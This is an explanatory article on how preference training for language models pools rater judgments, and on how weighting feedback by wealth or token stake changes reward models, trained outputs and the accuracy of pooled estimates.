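# Whose preferences a model learns when feedback is weighted by wealth or stake

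## How ratings train a model and how votes acquire weights

Preference training is the stage in which developers adjust an AI language model to produce responses people prefer. Raters judge the model's outputs but disagree, so developers have to pool their judgments to train a single model. Any method of pooling gives each rater a weight, which is the share of the pooled result that their judgments determine. Weights can be equal, or they can depend on how much work each rater happened to do or on stake, meaning the money or digital tokens that a voter holds or locks up. Online communities have counted votes by stake since at least 2016, and a few AI projects now use stake to weight the feedback they train on.

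### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training sequence. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and then learns from example answers written by people. Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing one, so developers also collect comparisons, in which a rater chooses the better of two model responses to the same prompt.

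In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of such ratings, models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, but the choice alone does not show whether the rater was rewarding accuracy, caution or length.

From many comparisons the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. This number is the response's score, r. The standard assumption linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

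P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing an average over all n comparisons:

loss = −(1/n) × the sum, over all comparisons, of log P(the choice the rater made)

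In the final step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the language model's earlier behavior limits how much it can exploit flaws in the scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters may have no part in this last step, and the reward model scores responses that nobody has compared. Any weighting of the ratings used to fit the reward model therefore also affects how the language model responds to prompts that no rater saw.

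Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each response's score with a measure of how much more likely the model is to give that response than a fixed reference model is.

### Weights that nobody chose

The loss above has no place for the rater's identity. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on raters who use the same rating scale differently, makes the point directly: the standard calculation drops the label showing who gave each judgment. This may look like equal treatment, but it treats comparisons equally, which is a different thing from treating people equally. If rater i made n_i of the n comparisons, grouping the terms by rater turns the same loss into:

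loss = the sum, over all raters, of (n_i / n) × (average loss on rater i's comparisons)

A rater's weight is n_i / n, the fraction of all comparisons that the rater made. Suppose one person made 300 of a dataset's 1,000 comparisons and seventy others made ten each. The first person has a weight of 0.30 and each of the others has 0.01, so the first person's preferences count thirty times as much as any other rater's, even though nobody decided that they should.

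A developer could instead average each rater's ratings first and then average across raters, which gives every rater equal weight. The difference is sometimes small. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), weighting raters equally rather than weighting pairs of responses equally changed one summary statistic by less than a point in every category. The choice matters when prolific raters want something different from the rest.

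A rater's share of the total weight can also be a misleading measure of their influence, because raters do not all judge the same material. Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each rater sees only a small subset of the possible responses, with no guarantee about who judges which. Someone with 1% of the total weight might therefore supply every comparison on a narrow subject.

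The weights given to raters would matter little if raters differed only through carelessness. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) says standard RLHF implicitly assumes this, treating varied feedback as a noisy estimate of one true preference. Suppose 70% of the comparisons between two responses favor A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a lead of about 0.85 points, whether every rater picks A seven times in ten or seven raters in ten always pick A and the other three always pick B. In the second case, the 70% is a vote share, and changing the relative weights of the two groups would change it.

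Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues call this implicit pooling "rather intransparent or flawed" in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). It hides both the weights and the voting rule, which also affects the result. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each put a different option first, even though all three count every voter equally. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, treats the choice of rule as a value judgment. Under certain conditions, preference training itself behaves like a known rule, the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others.

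### Weighting votes by stake

In stake-weighted voting, somebody chooses the formula for the weights. A voter's weight is their stake divided by the total stake of everyone who votes. The stake usually consists of tokens, which are tradable digital units recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes one token, one vote as the standard rule in decentralized autonomous organizations, online bodies whose token holders vote on spending and software changes. It also cites evidence that, on average, only about 5% of circulating tokens are used in a vote. At that turnout, somebody who votes with 1% of circulating tokens casts a fifth of the vote. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) describes other systems that give users extra votes for locking their tokens for a period.

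There are two main arguments for weighting votes by stake, and Steem (2017), a blockchain project that pays people for social media posts, made both in its white paper. One is that voters with more at stake should take more care. Steem let members vote only with tokens they had committed, which they could withdraw only in thirteen weekly installments. Members who voted for bad content would thus reduce the value of tokens they could not quickly sell.

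But voters have reason to protect the token's price, and this encourages good judgment only if bad votes lower that price. The incentive is also weak for small holders, who bear a tiny part of any loss. Voters with a large share of all stake may have more to gain elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues observe that people who exploit token votes typically profit outside the voting system, for instance by draining a treasury.

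The other argument concerns Sybil attacks, in which one person runs several accounts to gain influence. If each account has one vote, a person can get ten votes by opening ten accounts. Splitting 100 tokens among ten accounts gains nothing when each token has one vote, because the total is still 100. Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2019) accept in *A Puff of Steem* that weighting votes by coins is an intuitively appealing way to align incentives and can make such attacks impossible, but they consider the correct design of these systems an unsolved problem.

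This argument correctly establishes that nobody can manufacture influence for free, but it leaves open whether those who can pay for influence should have it. A rich voter does not need false accounts. Bennett and colleagues find that in practice one token, one vote concentrates control among early investors, founders and other wealthy holders. *Designing a Token Economy* adds that when voting power depends mainly on a single factor such as staked tokens, it is difficult to resist both split identities and rule by wealth. The argument is also weaker for ordinary AI feedback, because a company that hires its raters can check who they are, which an open blockchain cannot do.

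### Questions of fact, questions of preference, and grounds for a weight

Whether extra care improves a pooled judgment depends on what the voters are judging. A pooled judgment about who is president of South Africa can be right or wrong, so one set of weights is better than another if it makes the right answer more likely. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on "epistemic democracy" (voting to settle questions of fact) that suggests input from a broader group generally improves accuracy.

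Whether the answer should come with advice to check a recent source is a question of preference. Some people welcome such advice and others find it tiresome. Moving weight from the second group to the first satisfies the first group more and the second less, but it doesn't correct an error, because neither preference is wrong. Even a large holder who takes great care over such a question will only record their own preference accurately. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, does have standards for cases without a correct answer. As Dai and Fleisig explain, it tests voting rules against principles, such as the principle that an option everyone prefers should win.

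Some questions involve both preference and fact. What a community finds offensive is a matter of preference for each member, but how those preferences are distributed is a fact, and an estimate of it can be wrong. Weighting by wealth will bias the estimate unless wealthy members share the views of the rest. The model of post ranking used by Kiayias and colleagues is an example. It defines a post's ideal score as the sum of all voters' opinions, counted equally, but the actual ranking weights each vote by the voter's coins.

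*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, each giving a different reason why their judgment should count. Raters who serve as an extension of the designers apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. OpenAI's researchers used raters this way for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with themselves. Raters who serve as evidence give the designers independent reason to believe something about the world or about what a community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic's early work here because the company mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Raters with authority count because of who they are. They resemble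 a "mini-legislature", which has standing because its members are randomly selected and representative and because the developer has agreed to be bound by it.

Coyne does not discuss money or stake, but each role implies a different justification for weights. Under extension, the justification is the designer's choice, so a designer who wants a model that pleases token holders can weight by tokens without needing any other reason.

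If raters are treated as sources of evidence, their votes should be weighted by accuracy. The case for weighting by stake then depends on the empirical claim that people with more at stake judge better, whether or not the stake is the cause. Statisticians already have a more direct method. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability parameter for each rater, so that the fit treats some people's choices as more informative than others'. Stake would be useful as a weight only if it predicted that reliability.

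Wealth gives voters authority only if there is a moral argument that it entitles them to a say. Steem's argument was that those who had contributed most to the platform, as measured by their account balance, should have the most influence over how it scored contributions. But according to its white paper, people can "buy in" as well as "work in", so a balance measures purchases as well as labor. Because buyers fund the project, they have a reasonable claim to control its treasury, as shareholders do, but a much weaker claim to control a model that answers questions for millions of people who own no tokens. Coyne's account of authority also depends on a representative sample, and a pool of voters weighted by holdings is nothing like one.

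The roles do not correspond exactly to the division between fact and preference. Coyne treats ratings about medication dosages as evidence about facts, and ratings about the offensiveness of words in popular music as evidence about preferences. A chatbot's tone falls mainly under extension, because the designers have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. Whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election falls under authority, even though who won is a matter of fact, because deciding whether the model should answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

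Most observations of stake weighting come from outside AI, from votes on posts at Steemit (the social network built on Steem) or on entries in token-curated registries, which are lists whose entries are added or removed by token-weighted vote. This evidence applies directly only to the few AI systems that use tokens, such as Bittensor and Reppo, and is an analogy for most AI feedback. Unequal weights work the same way mathematically in both settings, but people may behave differently, since raters whom a company pays for their time have no tokens to protect and no token price to watch. A token vote also usually decides one proposal or one entry, whereas a rater's comparison of responses helps train a reward model that then scores responses to any prompt.

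## What a reward model learns from raters with unequal weights

Ordinary preference training gives each rater a weight of n_i / n, the fraction of all comparisons that the rater made. Using other weights takes one change to the loss. If rater i has weight w_i, and all the weights sum to one, the weighted Bradley–Terry loss is:

loss = the sum, over all raters, of w_i × (average of −log P(the choice made) on rater i's comparisons)

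Setting every w_i to the same value counts raters equally, and setting w_i to a rater's stake divided by total stake gives stake weighting. A developer can get nearly the same result without changing the loss by collecting more comparisons from the raters who are meant to count for more.

### One prompt and two responses

Suppose raters compare only two responses, A and B, and rater i prefers A with probability p_i. Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B), and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) for the Bradley–Terry chance that somebody prefers A. With plenty of data, the weighted loss becomes:

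loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(d)), where p = the sum of w_i × p_i

The raters now enter the loss only through p, the weighted average of their probabilities of preferring A. The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. If the reward model is free to choose any gap, it therefore settles where σ(d) = p, which means:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove a slightly more general version in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. If raters compare a response with only one other, and each of the two wins at least once, the gap between their fitted rewards reproduces the observed share of wins exactly.

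In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 90 small raters together hold 40% of the stake, and each prefers response A to response B with probability 0.8. The other 10 raters hold the remaining 60%, and each prefers A with probability 0.2. With equal weights, the weighted probability of preferring A is p = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the reward model scores A 1.05 points above B. With stake weights, the same choices give p = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the model scores A 0.24 points below B.

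Individual raters' influence differs just as much. If one large holder began to prefer A every time, p would rise by 0.048, whereas the same change in a small rater would raise it by less than 0.001.

Strength of feeling has almost no effect on p. Someone who picks A 99% of the time has a personal score gap of about 4.6, and someone who picks it 99.99% of the time has a gap of about 9.2, yet both add nearly the same amount to p if their weights are equal. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example where this matters. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students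 badly. The bias in this example comes from who the customers are, but stake weighting could produce it even if half the customers were poor, provided the richer half held most of the stake.

Unequal weights also make the result noisier. The effective number of raters is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, each large holder has a weight of 0.06 and each small rater about 0.0044, so the squares sum to 0.0378 and the effective number is about 26, down from 100. If every rater makes a single comparison, the standard error of p is 4 percentage points with equal weights and nearly 8 with stake weights. An equally weighted dataset would almost never put A behind, but about one stake-weighted dataset in five would put A ahead, contrary to the large holders' preferences, because a few of those ten people happened to choose A.

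More comparisons per rater would remove this noise but not the bias toward the large holders, which the effective number does not measure. The formula also assumes that raters vary independently. If ten holders with a combined weight of 0.6 always voted the same way, they would count as one rater, and the effective number would drop below three.

### From scores to outputs

A gap of −0.24 is small, and a 44% share of the weighted vote is close to half. The last stage of training, in which the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses, determines whether its outputs are also close to evenly divided. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is usually β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A small β lets the scores move the model further.

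Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out where this training ends up if it runs to its optimum. For two responses, under either RLHF or DPO:

odds of producing A = (starting model's odds of A) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The paper gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In its example, when raters split 80–20 and β = 0.1, the trained model gives the more popular response 99.9999% of the time.

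In the stake-weighted example, the odds of A are 0.44 / 0.56, or about 0.79. The tenth power of that is about 0.09, so if the starting model was indifferent between the two responses, the trained model produces A about 8% of the time. The table shows how the outputs change with the large holders' combined weight while everyone's preferences stay the same. The first row is the equal-weights case.

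| Large holders' combined weight | Weighted support for A | Score gap | Outputs that are A, β = 1 | Outputs that are A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | +1.05 | 74% | 99.997% |
| 40% | 56% | +0.24 | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 | 44% | 8% |
| 70% | 38% | −0.49 | 38% | 0.7% |

With β = 0.1, nearly all the change in the model's outputs happens as one side's share of the stake rises from 40% to 60%. A holder who buys more stake in that range gains far more influence over the outputs than one who buys the same amount when one side already has a large majority.

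The result also depends on the starting model. A model that already favored A by nine to one would still produce A about 45% of the time after the same stake-weighted training. Large holders' control is therefore greatest on questions where earlier training left the model undecided.

Some developers skip this training and use best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both methods as ways of reweighting the starting model toward high-scoring responses, with β or N setting the strength. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B and N = 4, A is selected only when all four responses are A, which happens one time in sixteen, whether A trails by 0.24 or by 0.01. Training with no KL penalty goes further and puts all the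 probability on the top-scoring response, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery. For each query, the lottery picks one rater, with probability equal to their share of the labels on that query, and gives the answer that rater would choose. Each rater's influence is then proportional to their share of the labels. If those shares are the same for every query and each rater's choices are consistent, the lottery is known as random dictatorship. With stake weights, each large holder in the example would decide 6% of the answers and each small rater about 0.44%, and the answer would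 be A 44% of the time.

The proof uses the same balancing condition as the two-response case, with each pair of responses represented by the difference between their features, such as length or formality. Fitting the reward model makes its probabilities match the raters' choices on average, after both are multiplied by each query's feature difference. If each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of these features, it depends on the model's behavior only through that average. Each person is therefore equally well off under the trained model and the lottery, though the two may answer individual queries differently.

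Both results are correct, but they apply to different models. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that satisfaction is linear in fixed features and that the model receives the same mix of queries in use as in training. They also assume the model answers with its own fitted probabilities, choosing A 44% of the time when the fit gives A a 44% chance. This corresponds to the β = 1 column of the table in the two-response example. Slocum and colleagues assume that the scores match the raters' shares exactly and that optimization runs to completion, at the much smaller β that developers normally use.

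For chatbots the second description is probably closer, since developers do optimize against the scores. Real training stops short of the optimum, so 8% is better read as a sign of the direction of the effect than as a forecast. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO on a general dataset of chatbot comparisons, then asked it for very short stories about a doctor and a relative. It kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship. This is evidence of narrowing in general, but the experiment did not vary the raters' weights.

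Wojtowicz and colleagues compare each person's welfare with what it would be under a model that picks between the two responses at random. The small raters, who are outvoted, lose a little when A appears 44% of the time and about seven times as much when it appears 8% of the time. Some people can lose even when influence is proportional. In simulations with the preferences of 2,387 people who had rated chatbot responses, pooled training left some of them worse off than random choice would have.

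Amplifying the majority's preferences can be useful when raters disagree by mistake. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in one widely used dataset. Researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error, which favoring the majority filters out. Slocum and colleagues also propose a training objective with a separate setting for diversity. One value of this setting restores proportional outputs, but their models performed best somewhere between that value and standard training. Under stake weighting, however, the majority is determined by stake, so if the large holders share a mistaken belief, training will amplify it.

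### Three or more responses

When there are only two responses, the one preferred by raters with more than half the total weight gets the higher score. This is not always true with three or more. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit rules for combining votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a response to another, averaged over all the other responses.

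The proof is short. Let p(a,c) be the share of raters who prefer a to c. At the best fit, every response a satisfies:

λ × r(a) + the sum, over all other c, of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = the sum, over all other c, of p(a,c)

The right side is a's Borda count multiplied by a constant. The left side is the value the fitted scores predict for that total, plus a term from a small penalty of strength λ that keeps scores from growing without limit. Suppose a has a higher Borda count than b but a score no higher than b's. Then a's predicted chance of beating any third response is no higher than b's, its predicted chance of beating b is at most one half, and its penalty term is no larger. The left side for a therefore cannot exceed the left side for b. This is a contradiction, because each left side equals its right side and a's right side is larger than b's. So the response with the higher Borda count must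 have the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues define the shares p(a,c) as averages over any distribution of raters. Giving raters unequal weights only changes that distribution, so the same argument applies. Weighted fitting therefore ranks responses by a weighted Borda count, in which each rater's ranking counts in proportion to w_i.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can defeat a majority. Two voters rank three colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, even though three of the five voters put blue first.

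Suppose the blue-first voters hold a share w of the total weight and the red-first voters hold the rest. Red's score is 2(1 − w) + w = 2 − w, and blue's is 2w, so blue wins only if w is more than two thirds. The red-first group needs only a little over one third of the weight for red to win. At w = 0.6, as in the original example, the red-first group has 40% of the weight, and solving the fitting equations puts red about 0.3 points ahead of blue. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives every option equal probability, red would then make up about 95% of outputs.

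Green causes this result, although no voter ranks it first and every voter prefers red to it. Without green, blue beats red by 60% to 40%. With green present, the red-first voters put blue two places below red, while the blue-first voters put red only one place below blue. These rankings may not be sincere, since Borda counts give voters a reason to misreport. Adding more responses like green further lowers the weight that the red-first voters need. If there are m responses, and one group ranks red first and blue last while the other ranks blue first and red second, red wins whenever the first group has more than 1/m of the weight. With nine responses, about 11% is enough.

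This is a worst case, because it requires the larger group to like red nearly as much as blue. To give a rough sense of how often such reversals happen, Noothigattu and colleagues randomly sampled datasets in which majorities put three options in a clear order, and the Bradley–Terry fit departed from that order in 16.6% of them. The direction of the effect does not depend on wealth. A large holder with 35% of the stake can win this way against everyone else, as can small raters together holding 35% against a large holder, so owning most of the stake does not guarantee control of the reward model.

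A Borda count can still produce a reasonable outcome. In this example, somebody who values broad acceptability might prefer red, because it is everybody's first or second choice, whereas the smaller group likes blue least. The objection is that a 40% bloc can win or lose depending on which other responses the developer happened to include.

The theorem assumes that all pairs of responses carry the same total weight, which fails if people choose which pairs to vote on. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, reinterpreted here as stake cast on three options, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. Option a wins a majority of the stake in both of its contests, but the fit gives b the highest score, about 0.3 above a, because b won by a wide margin in the contest with the most stake. A large holder can thus lift b above a by voting heavily for b over c, without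 comparing b with a.

The other main assumption is that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the rest. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, so that changing one score changes others. It proves that such a model can rank b above a even when every voter prefers a. Real reward models are large neural networks, which are much more flexible than weighted sums but still far from unrestricted, since they have to score responses that no rater has seen. The Borda result is therefore an approximation for them. Raters' weights on one topic can also affect scores on another, and an exact threshold such as two thirds is unlikely to hold.

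### Whether majorities prevail after all

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why preference training works well if it can override majorities so easily. They answer that real datasets seldom contain several votes on the same pair. A second rating of every pair would double the cost, so usually only one rater judges each. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

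If exactly one rater judges each pair, every share p(a,c) is either 0 or 1, and a response's Borda count is its number of wins divided by a constant. A response that beats all the others has the most wins, so it gets the top score. Xiao and colleagues prove that under this condition the fitted reward model always ranks such a response first, and also reproduces the full majority ranking when one exists.

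The result holds, but the "majority" on each pair is one person. In the example of red, green and blue, with 60% of the weight on the blue-first group, suppose that a different rater compares each pair of colors, drawn with a probability equal to their weight. Red always beats green. Blue beats both other colors only if blue-first raters judge both of its comparisons, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Red beats both others with a probability of 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three colors beat each other in a circle and get equal scores. The fit respects the recorded votes every time, but blue is less likely to win than red even though most of the weight favors it.

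The condition therefore still holds when the weights only set each rater's chance of being assigned a pair to judge. Each pair still has one vote, and every vote counts the same in the loss, so the proof is unchanged.

Multiplying each comparison's term in the loss by the rater's weight is more damaging. Suppose red beats blue and red beats green in one comparison each, both judged by small raters with a weight of 1, and blue beats green in a comparison judged by a large holder with a weight of 100. Because red never loses, an unrestricted fit with no penalty on large scores would eventually rank it first, however small the weights behind it. But training stops after a limited number of steps. If all three scores start equal, the first step raises blue's score 49.5 times as much as red's. A developer who stops early, or who penalizes large scores heavily, will end up with blue ahead of red.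 With equal weights, the penalty doesn't cause this problem, because the Borda proof already allows for it.

When several people vote on the same pair, as is normal when token holders vote, the condition fails outright. The shares are fractions again, so the model again ranks responses by weighted Borda count, and a bloc with a little over a third of the weight can win. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. They suggest that developers who do collect several votes per pair first settle each pair by majority vote, then fit the scores to the results. This ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule, and it restores majority control with any number of responses.

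With unequal weights, the majority would be measured by weight. In the color example, blue would win once its supporters held more than half the weight, instead of two thirds, which would remove the smaller bloc's advantage. But a holder of 51% of the stake would decide every pair. The small raters in the two-response example would also fare worse, because A's 44% support would count as a loss to B, and the reward model would learn from data that showed no votes for A.

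## When weighting by stake makes a pooled judgment more or less accurate

On questions of fact, such as the safe dose of a drug, the only test of weighting by stake is whether it brings the pooled answer closer to the truth than equal weights would. That depends on how closely people's holdings match the quality of their information, and on how people vote once they know their votes count unequally.

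### The weights that accuracy calls for

Economists worked out the best weights for yes/no questions in the early 1980s. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) considers people who want the same outcome but differ in their ability to identify it, such as three department heads who run a firm together. If voter i is right with probability p_i, the best weight is the logarithm of that voter's odds of being right:

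weight of voter i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so the group should pick the option whose supporters have the larger product of odds. Berend and Sapir give this rule in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums.

Suppose four people are each right 60% of the time and an expert is right 90% of the time. If votes are weighted by accuracy, the expert gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so the expert outvotes all four and the group is right 90% of the time. With one vote per person, the group would be right 79% of the time. If votes are weighted by tokens and one of the four ordinary voters holds most of them, the group is right only 60% of the time.

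Accuracy seldom justifies weights as unequal as wealth. Someone who is right 99% of the time should get about eleven times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, but one person can easily hold a thousand times as many tokens as another. A ratio that large makes sense only when the person with less weight does barely better than a coin toss.

Shapley and Grofman set out the formula's conditions in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*. Voters must choose independently, each option must be equally likely to be correct before anybody votes, and somebody must know each p_i. Franz Dietrich shows that nobody needs to know each p_i if people report how confident they are instead of voting, because the report already contains the odds. That works only if they are honest and judge their own reliability well.

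When the answer is a number, the best weights for independent, unbiased estimates are proportional to precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's error:

weight of voter i = (1 / σ_i²) / (the sum of 1 / σ_j² over all voters j)

A person whose errors have twice the variance gets half the weight. Neither formula includes wealth, so weighting by stake can help only if stake predicts accuracy.

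### A model of token-weighted estimates

In *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, Tsoukalas and Falk (2020) model how accurately voters weighted by their token holdings can estimate the quality q of something, such as a news source applying to join a token-curated registry. Before looking at it, all voters expect quality μ, and true quality varies around μ with variance σ_q². Each voter then receives a private signal s_i, equal to q plus a random error with variance σ_i². The platform estimates q by averaging the votes, weighting each by the voter's share of the tokens, w_i.

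In the model, a more accurate estimate makes the platform, and therefore its tokens, more valuable. Each voter receives a share w_i of that value. Every voter therefore wants an accurate estimate, and large holders gain the most from one.

A truthful voter reports the best estimate that their own signal supports:

vote = β_i × s_i + (1 − β_i) × μ, where β_i = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_i²)

This is sensible caution, since part of any surprising signal is probably error. If everybody votes this way, the variance of the platform's error is:

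V = the sum of (w_i × β_i)² × σ_i² + σ_q² × (1 − the sum of w_i × β_i)²

The sum on the left comes from errors in the voters' signals and grows as weight becomes more concentrated. The remaining term arises because each voter has moved their estimate toward μ as if theirs were the only signal, which leaves the pooled estimate too close to μ.

If there are ten truthful voters and all variances equal 1, β_i is 0.5. With equal weights, signal error contributes 0.025 and caution contributes 0.25, for a total error of 0.275. If one voter holds half the tokens and the other nine share the rest equally, signal error contributes 0.069 and the total rises to 0.319. Someone who saw all ten signals could reduce the error to 1/11, or 0.091.

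Most of the distance from the optimum in this example comes from the voters' caution, not from tokens. Caution alone keeps the variance at 0.25 or more, however many truthful voters join. A platform that knows μ can correct for this by scaling up the pooled estimate's distance from μ. An appendix to the paper's 2019 version proves that a platform free to set its own weights can reach the optimum with truthful voters, provided it shares their prior expectation and they give their signals some weight.

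If the platform stretches the average but keeps the token weights, the accuracy lost to concentration becomes much clearer. When one person holds half the tokens, the effective number of raters is 3.6, and the lowest variance the platform can reach is 1 / (1 + 3.6), or 0.217.

| How people vote | Error variance, equal holdings | Error variance, one voter holds half |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully | 0.275 | 0.319 |
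| Truthfully, and the platform stretches the average | 0.091 | 0.217 |
| Strategically | 0.091 | 0.091 |

When voters are truthful and equally well informed, equal weights are always at least as accurate as token weights, and their advantage grows as holdings become more uneven. Token weighting can be more accurate only if some voters know more than others.

In Tsoukalas and Falk's example, two voters report truthfully. The better-informed voter's signal has a standard deviation of 1, while the other voter's signal and the prior each have a standard deviation of 1.5. Token weighting is more accurate than equal weighting when the better-informed voter holds between 50% and about 89% of the tokens, which is roughly 40% of all possible splits. It is most accurate at about 70%, which is that voter's share of the two signals' combined precision. When that voter holds nearly all the tokens, the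 pool makes too little use of the other signal, and equal weighting is more accurate.

The 40% figure treats every split of tokens as equally likely, which assumes that holdings are unrelated to knowledge. Among splits in which the better-informed voter holds more tokens, token weighting is more accurate than equal weighting about 77% of the time. However, it lowers the error variance by at most 0.04 compared with equal weighting, and raises it by 0.50 if the less-informed voter holds all the tokens. So token weighting is a good bet only if the platform is fairly sure that its large holders know more.

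### Strategic voters and what their votes record

The results change completely if voters choose whatever vote will make the platform's estimate most accurate, taking everybody else's votes into account. In equilibrium, a strategic voter replaces β_i with:

α_i = (1 / σ_i²) / (w_i × (1 / σ_q² + the sum of 1 / σ_j² over all voters j))

The platform multiplies each vote by w_i, but the voter has already divided by w_i, so holdings cancel out. Each signal is then weighted according to its precision, which makes the estimate optimal under both token weighting and equal weighting. In Tsoukalas and Falk's view, platforms that pool information well this way do so despite their token weights.

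Suppose the ten voters all expect a quality of 5, and each then receives a signal of 7. An honest vote would be 6. When one person holds half the tokens, that person votes 5.36 and each of the others votes 8.27, well above the signal they received. The weighted average is 6.82, which is the correct estimate from ten signals of 7.

These votes would make poor training data. The large holder has understated an opinion and the small holders have exaggerated theirs, so no vote matches what the voter believes. If a developer later counted everyone equally, the same ten votes would average 7.98, which is further from 5 than any of the evidence. Removing the weights afterward does not recover the opinions, because the votes depended on the weights in force when people cast them.

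To vote strategically, people also have to know everyone's holdings, how precise everyone's signal is, and who is truthful. A single truthful voter almost always keeps the group from reaching the optimum, even if everyone else adjusts. With equal weights, one truthful voter among the ten raises the variance only from 0.091 to 0.093, but if that voter holds half the tokens, it rises to 0.119. Each further voter who stops being strategic makes the estimate worse.

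In a laboratory experiment, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2025, *Ballot Richness and Information Aggregation*) compared ordinary majority voting with a rule that let people choose how much weight to put behind their vote. Choosing the weight improved decisions on average, but by less than theory predicted, partly because people with middling information overestimated the importance of their own votes. People seem able to partly match their influence to what they know, but this falls well short of the calculation in Tsoukalas and Falk's model.

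The model also lets a vote be any number, but much AI feedback is a choice between two responses. A small holder can then express a strong preference only by choosing a response, while a large holder can still hold back some votes. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2020), in *Blockholder voting*, find that a shareholder with many votes may use only some of them to avoid outweighing what others know. Suppose one voter has five votes, four others have one each, and each person is independently right 70% of the time. If the large holder casts all five votes, the group is right 70% of the time. If the large holder casts one, it is right 84% of the time. A rule that forces people to vote their whole stake would prevent large holders from holding back, although Bar-Isaac and Shapiro note that it might also encourage them to become better informed.

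### Whether stake makes people try harder

The main argument for stake weighting is that people with more to lose will take more care. The analysis so far has left this out by treating the quality of each signal as fixed. Tsoukalas and Falk add a stage before the vote in which each person can put in effort to get a more precise signal. They analyze this stage only for strategic voters, the case most favorable to stake weighting.

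Larger holders do make more effort, but because they own more of the platform and so gain more when its estimate improves, not because their votes carry more weight. Token systems usually combine paying people in proportion to their stake, which can make them more careful, with counting their votes in proportion to it. A platform that counted every vote equally but still let its token holders share in its value would get the same effort.

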